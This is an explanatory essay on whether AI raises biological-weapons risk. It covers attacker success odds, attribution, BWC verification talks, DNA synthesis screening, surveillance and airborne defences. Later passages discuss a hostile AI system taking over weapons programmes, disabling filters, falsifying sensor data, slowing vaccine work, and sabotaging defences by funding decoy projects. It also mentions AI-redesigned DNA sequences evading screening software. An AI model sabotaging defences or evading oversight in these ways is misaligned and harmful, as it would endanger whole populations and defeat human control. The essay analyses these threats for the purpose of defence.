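Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, takes the opposite view. She thinks AI helps a good deal with research and planning, but that an attacker would still have to produce the weapon and test it, which requires facilities, equipment and long experience. Every stage has to work. If there are seven stages and each has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing them all is

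$$0.5^7 \approx 0.8\%$$

If AI made one stage certain to succeed, the total would rise only to 1.6%, so Olvera expects help with planning to make little difference.

The same arithmetic is less reassuring if AI helps at every stage. If it made each stage 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the uncertain estimate from the trial, the chance of success at each stage would be 70%. The chance of completing all seven would be about 8%, ten times as high as before. The calculation also ignores that an attacker may be able to repeat a failed stage. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether AI's help will remain limited to the early stages or extend to the later, physical ones, where there is the least evidence.

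The risk also depends on how many people would try. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Dario Amodei worries that many people may be willing to kill millions if it were easy. If 100 independent attempts each had a 0.8% chance of success, there would be a 54% chance that at least one succeeded. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, replies in the same article that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and that those who do rarely have the expertise. Olvera adds that AI also makes bombs and cyberattacks easier, so it gives such people little new reason to choose biological weapons.

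The barriers have always been lower for governments, which can hire experts, build facilities and take their time. AI might let them manage with a smaller staff, leaving fewer people who could refuse to take part or warn the world. No published trial has measured how much AI would help with production and testing, and a realistic trial would require coming close to making the weapon.

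## Whether a biological attack could be stopped

Workers can refuse to make a biological weapon, but no one can recall it once it has been released. People in a city under drone attack know they are being attacked, whereas doctors may not notice a disease until enough patients fall ill. By then it may have spread through several rounds of infection, and it may look like a natural outbreak.

The victims may also never learn who attacked them. In 1979 a disease killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found that the cases lay in a line downwind of a military plant, as Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts. They eventually traced the outbreak to an accident in a secret weapons programme. Attribution has improved since the letter attacks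 of 2001, but the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former American policymakers, thinks the United States is "still not fully ready to determine responsibility" for the next attack, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

Uncertainty about who carried out an attack weakens deterrence. Suppose a government would gain 1 from an attack and lose 10 if the victims retaliated. If the victims had only a 1 in 20 chance of identifying the attacker, the expected loss would be 0.5, which is less than the gain, so the threat of retaliation would not be enough to prevent the attack.

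### Why states have held back

Even so, biological weapons have not become widespread as many commentators feared. States have good reason to avoid weapons that are hard to aim and may kill their own people. The Soviet Union's own programme killed Soviet citizens at Sverdlovsk. President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, warning that mankind already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". The United States also had nuclear weapons, which were a more dependable threat.

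A state that fears for its own people has a strong reason not to release a disease, but a weaker reason not to prepare one. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme even after it joined the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC).

Disease doesn't harm machines, so an AI system fighting for itself would lack most of these reasons once it no longer needed human workers.

### A treaty without inspectors

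The BWC has no formal system for checking that states comply. Checking would be difficult because a laboratory that makes vaccines uses much of the same equipment as one that makes weapons. In the 1990s, states began negotiating a protocol to strengthen the treaty, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

In 2022 the members set up a working group to try again, with 60 working days spread over four years. The group decides by consensus, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that most delegations broadly support its draft report but Iran and Russia have objected. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reported that in February the members still disagreed about whether all verification measures had to be legally binding.

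By the end of the August session, negotiators had agreed on 93.5% of the text, up from about 75% in February. This figure overstates how close the group is to success, because the chair had set aside some of the hardest issues, including how far the new bodies would need consensus, and no state has to honour its agreement to one paragraph if the whole report fails. The group had five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it reports to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding", according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

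Even a deal in December would not put inspectors in place. The report would recommend one new body to review science and another to support international cooperation. A draft from December 2025 proposed another working group to develop possible verification measures.

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged the other members to use the political opening and worry less about the details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* reports that the White House published no plan, and that American officials barely touched on verification at a side event they held in Geneva that December. They suggested that AI could help states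 fill in their declarations, flag worrying research and investigate attacks. In August 2026 the American delegation raised questions about the words "legally binding" in the text on verification.

AI might help inspectors decide where to look. Suppose a system examined 50,000 laboratories, five of them illegal, and flagged 90% of the illegal ones and 1% of the rest. It would flag four or five illegal laboratories and about 500 legal ones. Inspectors would have to visit them all, and states would have to trust whoever ran the software.

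In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) wants measures under the convention to cover threats that involve AI. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls an international agreement on such uses of AI "disconnected from reality". The record since 2001 supports his doubts about how quickly one could be negotiated. But a treaty would still be useful if it made secret programmes riskier for states to run, because a hostile AI system would gain most from taking over a programme that already had trained staff and equipment.

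### Stopping the work before an attack

Other defences don't need every country's consent. People can act at five points, from the first request for help to the treatment of patients:

| Measure | Who runs it | Compulsory in 2026? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Suppliers and screening firms | Partly, through conditions on American research funding | Many buyers fall outside the rules |
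| Safeguards in AI models | The developers | Partly, but developers choose most of the details | Some models have none |
| Early detection | Health agencies and laboratories | States must report serious outbreaks, but few have to search for unknown diseases | Routine tests look for known diseases |
| Clean air and protective equipment | Building owners, employers and health services | Mostly not | Few places have enough of either |
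| Treatment | Drug companies and health ministries | Mostly not | New medicines arrive after the disease has spread |

Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialised companies. A company that screens its orders compares the requested sequence with known dangerous ones and checks who the customer is. If something looks wrong, the company can ask questions or refuse the order. The check works the same way whether a person or an AI system planned the order.

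According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), nucleic acid screening in the United States began as voluntary guidance in 2010 and later became a condition of federal funding, but an executive order reversed that requirement in mid-2025. Legis1 (2026) reports that an industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, partly filled the gap.

The White House issued a replacement DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Anyone who takes federal money for life science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). These suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. Laboratory machines that print DNA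 must block jobs that an approved screener has not authorised, except in limited offline use. An institution that violates the policy can lose its federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening and can undercut suppliers that do. Congress is considering bipartisan bills to close this gap. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes one that would require screening by every company selling to American customers. Major American suppliers support a law covering the whole market. Researchers and former officials also called for mandatory screening in a June open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

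An American law would still leave other countries to set their own rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and thinks foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their American customers. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, aim to have more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030.

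Screening software also needs constant maintenance. In October 2025, researchers reported that some sequences redesigned by AI could get past it in computer tests. Hindustan Times notes that the researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and that screening companies had already released fixes. NIST's work on the new American standards depends on continued funding from Congress.

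Safeguards in AI models can stop someone before they order anything. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. They also filter the answers and block users who seem to be misusing the models, as Anthropic did with several scientists in September 2026. European law requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, but largely lets them choose how. Safeguards on chatbots do not cover specialised biological models. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke wrote in Science that AI can now compose viral genomes but that the governance to steer this safely does not exist, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. A filter would help against an attack by the AI system itself only if the system could not switch it off.

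### Noticing the disease and treating it

The usual laboratory test for a virus looks for a genetic sequence that scientists already know, so it can miss a new one. Sequencing reads the genetic material in a sample, so scientists don't need to know what to look for. How early it detects an outbreak depends on how many samples laboratories collect. Suppose a country of 100 million people sequenced samples from 2,000 random residents each week and detected every infection among them. If 10,000 people in the country were infected, the chance of finding at least one infection that week would be 18%. If 100,000 were infected, it would be 86%.

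Few countries search widely for biological threats. The chapter headings of *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treat Covid as a stress test that exposed failures in biological monitoring. The Washington Post reported in 2026 that the Trump administration's biodefence team had shrunk and its new safeguards were late. According to the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, the Commission on Biodefense wants the government to invest in AI for disease surveillance, diagnosis and treatment development.

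Treatment is the last step and takes the longest. Health organisations hope to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat, which would be extremely fast. But if cases doubled every five days, one case would become about a million in that time. If other measures slowed the doubling to every 20 days, one case would become only 32.

Countries also have to share samples and medicines. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but postponed the rules for sharing them. Nine rounds of talks have not produced a deal on those rules, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, and the deadline is now May 2027.

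### How far defences could slow a disease

Air filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps have an advantage over tests and vaccines because they reduce the spread of airborne diseases before anyone knows there is an outbreak. They are part of the case for defence in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published on his own website.

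He suggests that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, so that they can stay away from others, might cut it by a factor of 3. Strengthening the immune system in the nose and lungs might add a factor of 1.5. If each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others, roughly the figure for measles, then with all three measures each would infect

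$$\frac{15}{4 \times 3 \times 1.5} = \frac{15}{18} \approx 0.83$$

An outbreak shrinks when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. At an average of 0.83, a thousand cases would lead to about 5,000 more before the disease died out, instead of 15,000 in the next round of infections alone.

Buterin offers the three factors as plausible illustrations and puts their combined effect at "perhaps 10-20x". At 10x, each case would still infect 1.5 others, so the outbreak would grow.

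Multiplying the factors also assumes that each measure works equally well on whatever transmission the others leave, but the measures might overlap. Filtering the air in offices and schools and sending infected people home both protect colleagues and classmates, but the people sent home may infect their families. If 20% of transmission happened in homes that neither the filters nor the tests protected, each case would infect about 2.7 others. With a disease this contagious, the share of transmission that escapes both measures would have to stay below 2% for the outbreak to shrink.

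Adoption matters nearly as much. If each measure applied to a random 80% of transmission, the factors by which the three measures reduce transmission would fall to about 2.5, 2.1 and 1.4. Together they would cut transmission by a factor of 7.3, and each case would infect two others.

The measures also have to be in place early, because a week's delay can lead to millions more infections and nobody can fit filters in a country's schools and offices in that time. Suppose each round of infection takes a week and the outbreak starts with one person. After four weeks there are about 50,000 new cases, and after five weeks about 760,000. If the full set of measures began working after four weeks, about 250,000 more people would catch the disease. If it began working after five, about 3.8 million more would.

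Most diseases are much less contagious than this, so even imperfect defences could stop many outbreaks. If each case would otherwise infect three people, the outbreak would shrink even with 80% adoption, or with a fifth of transmission in unprotected homes. However, an attacker might choose a disease that the defences couldn't stop.

### Whether an attacker could plan around the defences

Buterin mainly objects that the hostile AI in AI 2027 gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. AI 2027's attack relies on infecting almost everyone before anybody notices, which widespread sequencing would make much harder.

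He expects such a war to harm people, but he thinks they may not have to fight it. An AI system that is already powerful has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it. RAND's researchers also thought the hard part of a biological attack would be reaching everyone.

Buterin says that the defences he proposes work only if the hostile AI does not control all the local authorities that run them, cannot hack them all at once, and does not persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves.

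Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, doubts that these conditions would hold. Kokotajlo (2025) accepts in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that a friendly AI could foil any particular plan, including a biological one, if it prepared carefully. He also expects a real conflict to be messier than his scenario. But he thinks a hostile system with a six-month lead would probably win, because it could find a strategy the defenders missed or sabotage their preparations. If every leading AI system were hostile, people would be relying on the attackers to build their defences.

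Tom Davidson of Forethought replied that a six-month lead matters less when physical equipment takes years to install. He also suggested that a company could catch sabotage by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defences, having human experts draw up their own list, and treating an obvious omission by the AI as a warning. Kokotajlo answered that the AI could fund many impressive projects and neglect the few that mattered, and that employees would never agree that this proved bad intentions. Davidson conceded that a company probably wouldn't make the effort.

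The answer depends partly on what kind of defence people build. A hostile AI system could falsify the results of a sensor network, or slow the development of a vaccine it was helping to design. It could not hack a simple air filter, and it would have trouble removing millions of them unnoticed. Kokotajlo's objection therefore applies less to equipment that people install early and can inspect themselves than to defences that depend on AI during the attack. But an attacker that knows about the filters can wait, or use drones instead.

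Buterin's case is considerably stronger if the attacker is a terrorist group or a small state, which cannot sabotage the whole world's preparations. Governments would still have to pay for the defences before an attack. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, noted in the same discussion that even Covid had not led to massive investment in fast defences.
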